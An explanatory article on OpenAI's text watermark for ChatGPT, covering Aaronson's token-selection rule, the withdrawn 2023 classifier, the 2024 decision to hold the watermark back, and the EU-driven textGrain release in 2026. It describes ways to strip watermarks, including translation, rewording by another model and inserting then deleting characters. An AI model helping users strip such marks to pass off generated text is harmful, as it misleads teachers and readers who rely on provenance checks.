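# OpenAI's text watermark for ChatGPT and the debate over releasing it

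## How can ChatGPT's word choices carry a hidden mark?

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in a language model's word choices. Readers cannot see it, but software that holds a secret number, the key, can test for it. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began work on a text watermark in 2022 but kept it out of its products. That decision became widely known through a Wall Street Journal report in August 2024, which the software developer Willison (2024) summarised. In October 2026, OpenAI announced a newer text watermark, textGrain, in response to European Union law (*Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, 2026).

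### How a model picks the next token

ChatGPT writes one token at a time. A token may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark, and there are about 100,000 of them, according to Scott Aaronson's November 2022 talk *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*. At each step, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token. A much simpler program then picks one at random according to those probabilities. In an August 2026 blog post for non-programmers, Bray gave the example of "my favorite tropical fruit is", after which the model might give "mango" a probability of one half, "lychee" one third and "papaya" one sixth.

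A setting called temperature controls how randomly the software picks each token. At temperature zero, it always picks the most probable token. Above zero, the same prompt can lead to many different texts, and people usually don't care which one they get.

A watermark exploits that indifference. It leaves the model unchanged and replaces the random draw with numbers that are computed from the key but look random to anyone without it. The room for a watermark depends on the entropy of each choice, a measure of how open the choice is. Entropy is −Σ p ln p, summed over the candidate tokens, where p is each token's probability. It is 0.69 for two equally likely tokens and nearly zero when only one token will do.

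### Watermarks, classifiers and metadata

Two other techniques are often called watermarking in public discussion. One is the AI-text classifier, which guesses from style whether a machine wrote a text, without a planted signal or a key. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives a fondness for the word "quietly" as one example of the habits that classifiers pick up. Classifiers can test text from any model, even if its maker doesn't cooperate, but people share the same habits. In an interview for the AI-safety podcast AXRP (2023), Aaronson recalled that early classifiers had mistaken parts of the Bible for machine writing. He also expected classifiers to get worse, since language models are trained to predict what a human would write.

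Provenance metadata is a signed record of origin that travels with a file or text. A cryptographic signature lets a checker confirm who issued the record and that nobody has altered it. In an August 2024 addition to *Understanding the source of what we see and hear online* (2024), OpenAI said the main appeal of this approach was that it produces no false positives, though its work on metadata for text was then at an early stage. But metadata is easily lost, for example when someone retypes a paragraph, whereas a watermark remains because it is in the choice of words.

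OpenAI could also store everything ChatGPT writes and look up suspect passages. Aaronson considered this and saw two problems. People change and excerpt what they copy, so the lookup would have to match fragments, and the results could then reveal what other users had been writing. A match also proves little when the text is something anybody would produce, such as a list of the first hundred prime numbers.

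### Aaronson's rule for choosing a token

Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin best known for his work on quantum computing, took leave in 2022 to work at OpenAI. He outlined the idea in a lecture that November and gave the formula in the AXRP interview of April 2023.

The scheme uses a pseudorandom function, which always returns the same output for the same input but whose outputs look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token, the software feeds the function the key, the last few tokens of the text and the candidate, and gets back a number r between 0 and 1. It then raises each r to the power 1/p, where p is the probability the model gave that candidate, and picks the token with the largest result.

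Suppose the function returns r values of 0.50 for "mango", 0.70 for "lychee" and 0.80 for "papaya". Mango's probability is one half, so its r is squared, giving 0.25. Lychee's r is cubed, giving 0.34, and papaya's is raised to the sixth power, giving 0.26. Lychee wins, although papaya had the highest r. An unlikely token's r is raised to a high power, so the token can win only if its r is very close to 1.

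The penalty is exactly the right size. Treat the r's as independent and uniform between 0 and 1, which is how they look across many keys. The chance that r^(1/p) falls below some level t is then t^p. For a given token to win at level t, two things must happen:

- its own result must land at t, which has probability density p·t^(p−1);
- every other token's result must fall below t, which has probability t^(1−p), because the other tokens' probabilities add up to 1−p.

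Multiplying the two cancels the powers of t and leaves p. This holds at every level between 0 and 1, so the token's total probability of winning is p, the same as in an ordinary draw. Aaronson said this surprised people because they expected a watermark to reduce quality, but this one leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

However, the guarantee holds only for each single token, averaged over keys. Once the key and the preceding tokens are fixed, the winning token is fixed too. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), a Meta paper on a watermark built on Aaronson's, points out that the same prompt therefore always yields the same answer, and that a text that repeats a phrase can get stuck in a loop because the repeated phrase produces the same r's again. Its remedy is to switch at random between two keys. Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, published on 2 December 2026, also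 keeps Aaronson's rule but draws on a larger stock of keys, with a hidden selection for each request. Aaronson had suggested in 2023 that one could blend the watermark with ordinary random sampling, though this would weaken the signal.

The number of tokens in each calculation is also a compromise. Aaronson's team used five, the candidate and the four before it. If the calculation used only the candidate, the key would favour the same words everywhere, and a reader might notice. With a very long run of tokens, changing a single word would spoil the calculation for a long stretch of text.

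### Reading the mark

The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, so it cannot recover the probabilities the model assigned. Aaronson's method does not require consulting the model again to see which words it would have picked, as the tester does in Bray's simplified account. Instead, the detector recomputes r for each token in the text and adds up ln(1/(1−r)). Each term is small for most values of r and grows quickly as r nears 1.

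In unmarked text, the r's have nothing to do with the words. Each token contributes 1 to the score on average, with a variance of 1, so a text of T tokens should score about T, give or take √T (one standard deviation). In watermarked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high r's, so the score is higher. Since the distribution of scores for unmarked text is known exactly, OpenAI or anyone else with the key could set the threshold for any false positive rate they wanted. A classifier's error rate, by comparison, has to be estimated from sample texts, and may differ for writers unlike those in the sample.

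How much the mark raises a text's score depends on the tokens' probabilities. If two tokens are equally likely, the software squares both r's, which does not change their order, so it picks the token with the larger r. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3 instead of 1/2, and the average contribution to the score is 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. After 36 such choices, an unmarked text would score about 36, with a standard deviation of 6, while a marked one would average 54, three standard deviations higher. Fewer than one in 200 unmarked texts would score that high.

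If the probabilities are instead 0.99 and 0.01, the model picks the likely token almost regardless of its r, and that token contributes 1.0065 on average. It picks the unlikely token once in a hundred times, only when its r is very high, so that token contributes about 5.19 on average. The weighted average is 1.048. The excess over chance has dropped from 0.5 per token to less than 0.05. Because random variation grows with the square root of the text's length, a signal one-tenth as strong needs about a hundred times as much text to detect.

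| Probabilities of the two tokens | Entropy | Average score per marked token | Tokens until the expected score is three standard deviations above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.69 | 1.50 | 36 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.33 | 1.26 | about 140 |
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 0.06 | 1.05 | about 3,900 |

At these lengths, the average marked text just reaches the detection threshold. Roughly half of marked texts would still fall short, so a detector needs longer texts to find most of them.

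Aaronson proved a general version, in which the number of tokens required grows as 1/δ² times log(1/α), where δ is the average entropy per token and α is the acceptable chance of error. Cutting the chance of error from one in a hundred to one in ten thousand therefore only doubles the number of tokens required, but halving the average entropy quadruples it.

This is why short, factual and mathematical texts carry so little signal. Aaronson's examples were a list of prime numbers, where only the spacing and formatting can vary, and the phrase "The ball rolls down the", after which the model gave "hill" a probability of more than 99%. Anthropic, whose own watermark follows the same principle, adds the word after "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia", and most computer code. Short texts also contain few places where the model has a choice. A better formula can't fix this, because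 a watermark that preserves the text has no alternatives to choose from when only one next token is acceptable. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports the same weakness on mathematics for textGrain.

The key has to stay secret for the result to be reliable. If OpenAI published it, anyone could check a text without asking the company, which Aaronson counted as an advantage. But a cheat could then keep altering an essay until its score fell below the threshold, and a forger could add the mark to text ChatGPT never wrote. Aaronson wanted a scheme with a public key for checking and a private key for marking, but said in 2023 that he did not know how to build one.

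### The green-list method

The best-known alternative from the same period does change the probabilities. Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023), pick a random set of "green" tokens before each word and make them more likely to be chosen. The detector looks for more green tokens than chance would produce. Unlike Aaronson's adjustments, these changes do not average out. If each token had an even chance of being green and green tokens got four times their usual weight, a token with a probability of 0.10, competing against one of 0.90, would come up about 13% of the time. Kirchenbauer and colleagues found the effect on text quality negligible. Sander and colleagues say that the method degrades the output, though they are promoting a rival one. A company that adopts a green list has to decide how much distortion to accept, a decision it would not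 face with Aaronson's rule.

### What is known about OpenAI's prototype

Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a working prototype of the watermark. Aaronson said in the November 2022 lecture that it seemed to work "pretty well", and that a few hundred tokens were enough for a reasonable signal. The arithmetic above makes that plausible. At 300 tokens, three standard deviations correspond to an excess of about 0.17 per token, which is what one would expect from prose that mixes open choices with forced ones. But the remark was informal, and he gave no detection rate or false positive rate. He hoped at the time that future GPT models would include the watermark.

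Aaronson's slides for *Reform AI Alignment*, a May 2023 talk, list the watermark as a "non-deployed prototype; paper in preparation". Sander and colleagues credit the proofs to a 2023 presentation by Aaronson and Kirchner, and the formal write-up of those proofs to other researchers. The idea has since spread beyond OpenAI. Anthropic traces its own family of watermarks to Aaronson's 2022 proposal. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, an October 2025 talk, Aaronson calls the watermark in Google's Gemini "extremely similar" to his.

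It is less certain that the tool OpenAI was holding back in 2024 used exactly this formula. The company's August 2024 update confirms that its teams had "developed a text watermarking method" and discusses how well it survived editing, but does not explain how it worked. Aaronson's remark in 2025 that OpenAI "never deployed my method" suggests that his method and the tool were the same or closely related. The update omits the details that would settle the question, such as the length of the token runs, the detection threshold and any blending with ordinary randomness. OpenAI did issue a technical report with textGrain, and *TextSeal2* (2026), another watermarking paper, cites that report.

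## Why did OpenAI hold the watermark back?

While the watermark was still a prototype, Aaronson and Kirchner helped OpenAI build a different detector, an AI-text classifier. The company released it on 31 January 2023, two months after ChatGPT. *ChatGPT just created a new tool to catch students trying to cheat* (O'Brien and Gecker, 2023) reported that New York City, Los Angeles and other large school districts had already begun to block ChatGPT. In a case study for the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group that publishes guidelines on AI-generated media, OpenAI (2024) explained that educators and others had asked for clarity about detection. Other classifiers were circulating at the time without a clear account of their limits.

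### The classifier of 2023

The classifier was a language model that OpenAI had trained further on pairs of texts about the same topic, one written by a person and one by a machine. Users pasted in a passage and received one of five verdicts, from "very unlikely" to "likely" AI-generated. OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) reports that, on a "challenge set" of English texts, the classifier labelled 26% of the AI-written texts and 9% of the human-written ones as likely AI-written.

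If a teacher had checked 100 essays, 20 of them by ChatGPT, the classifier at those rates would have flagged about five of ChatGPT's essays and about seven by students. A flagged essay would therefore more likely have been a student's own work than ChatGPT's. The rates for ordinary essays may have differed from those for the challenge set, but OpenAI itself called the classifier very unreliable on passages under 1,000 characters and recommended it only for English. Jan Leike, then head of the company's alignment team, told O'Brien and Gecker that "it shouldn't be solely relied upon when making decisions".

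OpenAI withdrew the classifier on 20 July 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy". The case study also cites concern that people would base consequential decisions on the tool despite the warnings. OpenAI concluded that users may overlook a detector's limits and trust it too much.

After OpenAI shelved its classifier for detecting AI text, Toby Walsh, an AI professor at UNSW Sydney, said that if the company behind the chatbot had given up, there was "probably no hope for outsiders", according to Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns*. But OpenAI, unlike outsiders, could plant a signal in the text. The Wall Street Journal later reported that OpenAI's watermark was ready for release at about the time the company withdrew the classifier.

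### A pledge that left out text

In the same week, OpenAI and six other companies made voluntary commitments to the US government. The fifth, in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), was to develop ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content is AI-generated", using watermarks, provenance records or both, but it did not cover text.

Many people understood the pledge more broadly. The *Columbia Journalism Review* quoted a looser White House wording about making sure "that users know when content is AI generated". *Bravo to AI Companies That Agreed to Voluntary Commitments*, a letter in a newsletter, called the promise of watermarks "concrete and actionable" and a test of whether voluntary regulation could work. This broader reading would have obliged OpenAI to mark ChatGPT's writing, but the commitment the company made left it free to hold its text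 watermark back.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had also raised expectations in June 2023, when he told the EU commissioner Thierry Breton on video that he "would love to show" what OpenAI was doing with watermarks "very soon", according to Dawn's *Tech titans promise watermarks to identify AI creations* (2023).

### What the Wall Street Journal found

The Journal published its report on 4 August 2024. Its reporters had seen internal documents and talked to people who knew the project. Daily Nous' *OpenAI Has Kept Secret an Accurate ChatGPT Detector for Two Years* (2024), a post on a news site for academic philosophers, and Willison both quote enough of the report to show which details came from the documents and which came from people.

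| Finding | The Journal's evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI had debated the project for roughly two years, and it had been ready for about a year | Internal documents and people familiar with the matter |
| Release was "just a matter of pressing a button" | One unnamed person |
| The watermark was 99.9% effective when ChatGPT had created enough new text | Internal documents |
| The public supported a detection tool by four to one | Internal documents |
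| The tool could disproportionately affect non-native English speakers | An OpenAI spokeswoman |

The 99.9% figure applied only when there was enough text, but some coverage soon dropped that condition. BGR's *OpenAI has a tool that can tell if you use ChatGPT* (2024), for example, said the tool could detect 99.9% of ChatGPT's text. Justin Fisher, commenting at Daily Nous, objected that "enough" text might mean many books' worth, and that the figure revealed little about student papers or lightly edited text.

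Fisher was right to insist on the condition, since almost any detection rate is possible with a long enough text. But the length needed is probably closer to an essay than a book. To catch 99.9% of marked texts while wrongly flagging one unmarked text in 1,000, the average marked text must score about 6.2 standard deviations above chance. Aaronson's remark about the prototype implies that marked text exceeds the chance score by about 0.17 per token, so this would take some 1,300 tokens, or about 1,000 words. The estimate assumes unedited prose and an illustrative false positive rate, because the 99.9% figure came without one.

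### Two surveys in one month

In April 2023, OpenAI surveyed ChatGPT users and commissioned a worldwide survey of the general public. Respondents to the public survey supported "the idea of an AI detection tool" by four to one, according to the Journal passage that Willison quotes. The public survey was probably the 2023 poll of 18,000 people in nine countries that OpenAI mentions in its case study, although the company does not connect the two.

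Among surveyed ChatGPT users, 69% thought cheating-detection technology would lead to false accusations. Nearly 30% said they "would use ChatGPT less if it deployed watermarks and a ..." BGR and Futurism both reported that these users would stop using ChatGPT, a much stronger claim. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Leadership Split Over In-House AI Watermarking Technology* describes the respondents as loyal users.

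The two results are compatible, because someone could want AI text to be detectable in general and still switch to a competitor if only ChatGPT's text carried a mark. The published result also doesn't show how many users would have minded if every company had watermarked its text, so it supports a common rule at least as well as it supports doing nothing. Some of the 69% may have been thinking of a tool like OpenAI's error-prone classifier, which was still online in April 2023.

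### The argument inside the company

Staff who favoured release thought the watermark could do a lot of good and that OpenAI shouldn't delay it any longer, according to Android Authority. They expected it to help teachers in particular. Opponents had worried it would make ChatGPT's writing worse, but OpenAI found no loss of quality. Altman took part in the discussions without pushing for release, according to The Digital Speaker's *AI Detection*, a commentary critical of him.

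The company also had to decide who would get the detector. If too many people could use it, someone might work out the pattern and learn to defeat the watermark. Staff discussed offering the detector to educators, or to outside companies that help schools identify AI-written work.

The Decoder (2024) reported that OpenAI took up the watermark again in early June 2024 and decided to evaluate less controversial alternatives. It also wanted a plan by the autumn for influencing public opinion and legislation on AI transparency. Without one, "we risk credibility as responsible actors", The Decoder quotes from the Journal. According to the Journal, the user survey had "loomed large" over the later discussions.

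### OpenAI's reply

On the day the report appeared, OpenAI added a note to a May blog post about identifying AI-generated media, saying it would "continue to consider" the watermark while researching alternatives. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI can detect text generated by ChatGPT* (2024) reported that the company had no plans to release the tool soon, but the note contains no such statement.

OpenAI described the watermark as "highly accurate" and effective even against "localized tampering, such as paraphrasing". That fits a scheme like Aaronson's, in which changing one token affects at most five calculations, so the signal remains in the rest of the text.

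The watermark was weaker against changes to the whole text, and OpenAI called circumvention "trivial" for bad actors. It listed translation, rewording by another model, and asking ChatGPT to insert a special character, such as an emoji, between every two words and then deleting those characters. In Aaronson's scheme, ChatGPT's choice of each word would have depended on the preceding tokens, including the inserted characters. After the deletion, the detector would run its calculation on different tokens and get unrelated numbers.

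OpenAI also worried about stigma. Its research suggested that the watermark could affect some groups more than others, such as non-native English speakers who use AI as a writing tool. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Hesitant to Release ChatGPT Detection Tool* likened this to the bias of other AI detectors, but that is a different problem, because biased detectors wrongly flag text that people wrote themselves. OpenAI was worried about people who had a good reason to use ChatGPT and whose text would be flagged correctly, so a more accurate detector would not help them.

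OpenAI also pointed out that a low false positive rate still produces many false positives at high volume. It gave no numbers, but a detector that wrongly flags one unmarked text in 10,000 would flag 1,000 in every ten million. With a stricter threshold, the detector would wrongly flag fewer texts but miss more marked ones. The company also said it had put images, audio and video first because they were widely considered riskier than text, given what its models could do at the time.

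Neither the note nor the statement that a spokesperson emailed to Gizmodo mentions the user survey or the possibility of losing customers. The statement cites circumvention, the effect on "non-English speakers" and the likely impact beyond OpenAI. Aaronson later gave a different account in his 2026 blog post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*. He wrote that OpenAI's leadership had decided against deployment, "worried mostly about risks to the product", meaning that customers would dislike the idea and leave for a model without a watermark. Aaronson had an interest in seeing his own method adopted, but his account agrees with the Journal's on how much the user survey mattered.

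OpenAI had already raised a technical objection to watermarks five months before the Journal's report, when it wrote in the case study that image watermarks were relatively easy to evade. Yet it wrote in the same document that even unsophisticated people could strip the metadata from an image by taking a screenshot, and in early 2024 it began adding such metadata to every DALL·E 3 image anyway. The fear of losing users explains the different treatment of text better than ease of removal does, although the risk of false accusations, which signed metadata avoids, may also have played a part.

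### Signed metadata for text

OpenAI described metadata as a "particularly promising" alternative for text. To sign a passage, a company computes a short fingerprint of it, which changes if even one letter changes. It then combines the fingerprint with a private key to produce a signature, which it attaches to the text. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, whereas Aaronson did not know how to make a watermark publicly checkable. A student's own essay could not acquire a valid OpenAI signature by chance, and a forger would need the private key, so OpenAI could say there are no false positives.

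A valid signature does not prove that ChatGPT composed the text. If a student pasted in an essay and asked ChatGPT to repeat it word for word, the output could carry a valid signature. A watermark would leave almost no trace, since the model would have hardly any choice of words.

The larger weakness is that copying plain text from ChatGPT into an essay doesn't copy the signature. Even if it did, correcting a comma would break the match with the fingerprint. A missing signature is therefore no evidence of who wrote the text. OpenAI had objected that bad actors could easily get round the watermark, but they could get round metadata just by copying and pasting, even unintentionally. Signed text would mainly help people who want to show where their words came from, and few students who cheat want to do that.

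### Reactions in 2024

Much of the disagreement among commentators was about whether a watermark is worth having if determined people can remove it. Ian, a Daily Nous commenter who had taught for 15 years, compared it to a speed limit, which slows traffic even though some drivers will always break it. In his experience, students who cheated with AI rarely tried to hide it, and a little extra effort would deter most of them. Brookings' *Detecting AI fingerprints* had made a similar case that January, arguing that watermarks could realistically identify most AI-generated content, mainly from popular models, but would be of limited use where the stakes were high.

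Nate Sharadin, another commenter, considered such detectors useless, since a student could ask a second model to paraphrase the text. He added that a company can only recognise the output of its own models, so a negative result never shows that a person wrote the text. Willison thought watermarking was "both ineffective and a competitive disadvantage" because people determined to cheat could choose among several capable models without a watermark.

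Others argued about users who weren't cheating at school. A commenter named Simon worried that readers would reject a government report as good as any other, or better, if they knew AI had helped write it. Another, DoubleA, replied that if people would reject it for that reason, they should be told. Futurism was impatient with OpenAI's caution and found it hard to see any risk beyond the company losing users.

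If competition was the obstacle, a rule for the whole industry could remove it. *Watermarking Is a No Go*, a letter published in a newsletter, blamed the financial incentives of a competitive market. Jason Kay, at Daily Nous, wanted governments to compel AI companies to watermark. Kay pointed out that printer makers have for decades added tiny yellow dots to printed pages that can identify the machine and the time of printing.

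Google had already announced in May 2024 that it was applying its SynthID watermark to text in the Gemini app, and in October it made the code available to other developers. OpenAI had asked users in its survey to imagine a rival without a watermark. Google no longer fitted that description, though ChatGPT still had other competitors. CJR reported in late October that OpenAI was still holding its tool back. Aaronson had hoped that California would settle the matter by requiring all AI companies to watermark, but the state's legislation covered only audiovisual content.

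## What made OpenAI watermark text in 2026, and what did it release?

In October 2024, two months after the Journal's report, Google DeepMind published a paper in *Nature* on SynthID-Text, the watermark it was already using in Gemini. The paper included a test on live users, and OpenAI had published nothing comparable about its own tool.

### Google's test on Gemini users

SynthID-Text chooses each token by a tournament. The software draws several candidates according to the model's usual probabilities, and numbers computed from the key decide which one wins. Suppose "mango" and "lychee" are equally likely, the software draws two candidates, and the key gives mango the higher number. Lychee wins only if both draws are lychee, which happens a quarter of the time, so mango's chance rises from 50% to 75%. Other keys give lychee the higher number just as often, so each word's chance is still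 50% when averaged over keys. The draws remain random, so the same prompt can still produce different answers.

According to Anthropic, DeepMind ran a live test in which a watermarked model handled some of Gemini's traffic, and compared its thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings with the unmarked model's. It found no statistically significant difference. In a separate controlled study, people compared marked and unmarked answers side by side and saw no difference in quality.

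Thumbs-up ratings are a crude measure, but they come from ordinary use, and the result is consistent with OpenAI's internal finding that its own watermark did not make ChatGPT's writing worse. However, ratings of single answers can't show whether people would leave a service because it marks their text, which was the concern raised by OpenAI's user survey.

### A legal duty from August 2026

The European Union then made marking compulsory. Article 50(2) of its AI Act requires providers to ensure that synthetic audio, images, video and text are "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated", as quoted by CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow. The clause applied from 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply.

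The clause explicitly covers text, unlike the 2023 White House pledge. It makes the company that provides the system responsible for the marking, not the person who uses the output. The marking must be effective and robust only as far as is technically feasible, and tools that merely assist with standard editing are exempt. The clause does not require a watermark or any other specific technique.

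A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content gives the practical details. Companies that sign it commit to marking generated text and giving certain outside organisations a way to detect the marks. According to Information Age, the code exempts very short text, and its signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. Anthropic put the total at around 190 signatories. The European Commission had also paid an independent expert to study the options for text (*Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content*, 2026).

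OpenAI announced its support for the code in June. In August, a help page still described marks for text as OpenAI's "goal". OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) records that the company had already begun adding Google's SynthID watermark to images in May and to audio in July. In an October update to that page, OpenAI said it was extending the work to text in the EU "to comply with the EU AI Act".

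The law also reduced the risk of losing users in the EU, which the user survey had pointed to. Every provider there had the same duty, so users could not avoid marking by switching to another law-abiding service. Elsewhere, OpenAI could still lose users to a company without a watermark, which may help explain why it watermarked text by default only in the EU.

### Worldwide or only in the EU

Anthropic announced in August that it would use a version of SynthID-Text to mark Claude's text everywhere, explaining that "we don't yet have a durable way to scope it by region." The mark applies to text generated through Claude's apps, Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software calls a model), and cloud services that offer Claude.

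Anthropic's help page *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with marked output by early December, including some released long before the deadline. For six of the older models, the mark may be unreliable if a developer changes the temperature or related settings.

OpenAI's announcement of 5 October took a narrower approach. Rijo reports three sets of terms:

- Eligible text from ChatGPT and from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, would carry the watermark for EU users on all plans, "over the coming weeks".
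- API customers in any country could switch it on for selected models, but it would stay off unless they did.
- OpenAI would work with cloud companies so that customers who reach its models through them could use the watermark too.

OpenAI said it was "not making text watermarking a global default at launch" and wanted to learn from how it was used. Rijo notes that the company did not specify which output was eligible or which API models were included.

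Because the default varies by region, a missing watermark is weaker evidence that ChatGPT didn't write a text. A student in Paris can hand in text that a friend generated in New York, and a detector would correctly find no watermark. The API terms leave a similar gap, since a company that builds a writing tool on OpenAI's models decides whether to mark the output. Anthropic's API customers don't have that choice. A company that serves people in the EU may have its own duties under the AI Act, but OpenAI leaves the customer to judge whether it does.

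It is unclear how much of ChatGPT's EU text carried the watermark by 2 December. The Japanese company TIMEWELL (2026), in an explainer updated on 6 November, described the rollout as "EU-first, rolling out" but could not confirm that the mark had reached users. *TextSeal2* lists OpenAI among the companies that deploy a text watermark, without giving the extent of the rollout. Most outsiders cannot check, because the mark is invisible and OpenAI decides who may use the detector.

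### How textGrain tilts the odds

OpenAI published a technical report with the announcement, *textGrain: Entropy-Calibrated Watermarking for Language Model Text*. Its first author, Xiang Li, was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Pennsylvania, and its corresponding author, Weijie Su, was a researcher at OpenAI. Li explained the idea in an interview for *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, an article by 樊 (2026) in the newspaper China Science Daily.

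In Li's example, a model writing a sentence about today's weather gives "warm" and "cold" a probability of 50% each. Half of the possible keys raise "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. Averaged over all keys, each word still has a 50% chance, and either word remains possible under any particular key.

The example fits in a small table. The key and the preceding tokens select one of two equally likely columns, and the model then picks a word by ordinary random sampling, using the probabilities in that column.

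| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| "warm" | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| "cold" | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Total | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

In column 1, "warm" has 0.35 out of 0.50, or 70%. The rows still add up to the model's original probabilities, so the tilts cancel.

The full method applies the same bookkeeping to the whole vocabulary. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, set out the steps for each token:

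1. The software uses the key and the preceding tokens to sort the vocabulary into blocks. It also fills a table with random-looking numbers, one row for each block.
2. It spreads each block's probability across the columns, putting more of it where the numbers are high. Every row must still add up to the block's original probability, and every column must carry equal weight. Mathematicians call this an optimal transport problem.
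3. It selects a column from the key, and the entries in that column become the tilted odds for the blocks.
4. It draws a block at random according to those odds, then a token from within the block in the model's original proportions.

An entropy budget limits how much entropy the second step can remove. The formula from the first section gives entropy in bits when the logarithms are base 2. An even choice between two words has 1 bit of entropy and a 70/30 choice has about 0.88 bits, so the watermark in Li's example removes about 12% of the entropy at that point. A budget of zero would leave no watermark. In Aaronson's scheme, the key and the preceding tokens completely determine the choice, so the entropy falls from 1 bit to zero.

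To test a text, the detector rebuilds the table for each token and looks up the number for the token's block and the selected column. It rescales that number to y, between 0 and 1, and adds up ln(1/(1−y)), the same score Aaronson used. Unmarked text again averages 1 per token. Each run of preceding tokens counts only once, so a repeated phrase cannot inflate the score.

樊 reports that OpenAI tested the watermark on its frontier model Astra and found no practically significant loss on several standard benchmarks. One would expect this from tilts that cancel, but benchmarks mostly check whether answers are right and could miss a change in style. OpenAI also said that textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tried, including SynthID-Text, but gave no figures for the comparison.

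Li also cautioned that, although the method works in principle for any language, settings tuned on English don't carry over directly to Chinese, and the entropy budget must be recalibrated. Most European languages are closer to English than Chinese is, but OpenAI introduced textGrain for a region with 24 official languages, so results in English may not hold for all of its users there.

No known account describes textGrain as the tool that OpenAI withheld in 2024. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee trace textGrain to academic work on optimal transport and on removing the bias from green lists, and include Aaronson's scheme among its predecessors. If the withheld tool followed Aaronson's rule, as his later remarks suggest, textGrain uses the same scoring formula but chooses tokens differently. OpenAI was therefore probably not just waiting until 2026 to turn on a finished product.

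### Varied answers or a strong signal

The randomness that textGrain preserves limits how much evidence its watermark can give a detector. *TextSeal2*, Meta's paper on a rival watermark, proves that when a method's tilts cancel, the evidence per token cannot exceed the entropy the method removes.

Li's example shows how much more text a detector needs when the key only tilts each choice instead of settling it. Each bit of evidence doubles the odds that a text carries the mark, so odds of about 1,000 to one require ten bits. If the key settled every choice, ten even choices would be enough, because unmarked text would match the key all ten times only once in 1,024 attempts. With a 70/30 tilt, each choice yields about 0.12 bits, so reaching the same odds takes about 84 choices on average. Both figures assume an ideal detector that has the model's probabilities. A real detector has only the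 text and the key, so it needs more choices.

Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee studied how the text length needed for detection grows as editing removes more of the mark and the model's output becomes more predictable. In their analysis, ε is the share of tokens that still carry the mark, and Δ is the probability that the next token is not the most likely one. The number of tokens needed grows roughly as 1/(ε²Δ²) for textGrain with a fixed number of columns, and roughly as 1/(ε²Δ) for Aaronson's scheme with the best possible detector. Halving ε quadruples the length for both schemes, but halving Δ quadruples it for textGrain and only doubles it for Aaronson's.

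Most of that advantage disappears if Aaronson's scheme is paired with the simple summed score, which grows at about the same rate as textGrain's. The theorems describe how requirements grow in very long texts, so they don't predict the detection rate for a particular essay. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee attribute the loss to the limited number of columns, not to the entropy budget. They built a toy scheme with the same entropy loss that remained detectable where textGrain did not. Adding columns would help up to a point, but would require more computation for each token.

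Meta's researchers compared watermarking methods on Qwen3.5-9B, a Chinese open-weight model, using 200-token answers to everyday questions. They adjusted each method until the answers were equally varied and allowed one false positive in 1,000. The methods included their own older TextSeal and AutoMark, which blends Aaronson's keyed numbers with fresh random noise.

They repeated the test with speculative decoding, a common way to speed up a language model. A small model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them together and replaces the first one it rejects. The replacement tokens are hard to watermark and made up about a third of the text in these experiments.

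| Method | Answers detected, ordinary generation | Answers detected, speculative decoding |
|---|---|---|
| SynthID-Text | 89% | 50% |
| TextSeal | 81% | 71% |
| AutoMark | 91% | 60% |
| textGrain | 89% | 67% |
| textGrain with its own speculative procedure | not given | 84% |
| TextSeal2 | 91% | 89% |

In ordinary generation, the differences between textGrain, SynthID-Text, AutoMark and TextSeal2 are within the margin of error, but they are larger with speculative decoding. textGrain's own procedure recovers most of the loss, but the large model then accepts fewer drafts and produces about 5% fewer tokens per round. Meta's researchers also found that textGrain added one to three milliseconds per token, or 0.2 to 0.4 in a stripped-down version. They were promoting their own method and timing their own implementation of OpenAI's, so OpenAI's delays may differ.

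These results don't contradict the theorems, because Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee compared textGrain with a scheme that leaves no randomness, while Meta adjusted every method to give equally varied answers.

Variety weakens detection more in TextSeal, because the detector has no record of which of the two keys produced each token. The detector averages the two keys' scores, which halves the excess over chance but reduces the random variation by only a factor of √2, so it needs about twice as much text. TextSeal2 avoids this by blending the two keys into one set of numbers that the detector can reconstruct.

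### Who may check a text

OpenAI accepts applications to use its detector only from researchers and "expert organizations", and decides case by case. The detector shows whether text contains an OpenAI watermark, without revealing the user, the prompt or the conversation. The company said it kept the tool off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". Anyone can use its checker for images and audio.

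Most teachers therefore cannot use the detector, although a main argument inside OpenAI for release in 2024 was that it would help them. Anthropic also limits access, but its list of eligible organisations includes educational ones, alongside regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers and EU civil society groups. A university might qualify, but a teacher acting alone probably would not. A teacher would also need access to several companies' detectors, because each detector recognises only its own company's watermark.

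OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which would let outsiders study the method and run it with their own keys. They would still need OpenAI's secret key to test text from ChatGPT. Without that key, a student accused because of a positive result could not independently repeat the test.

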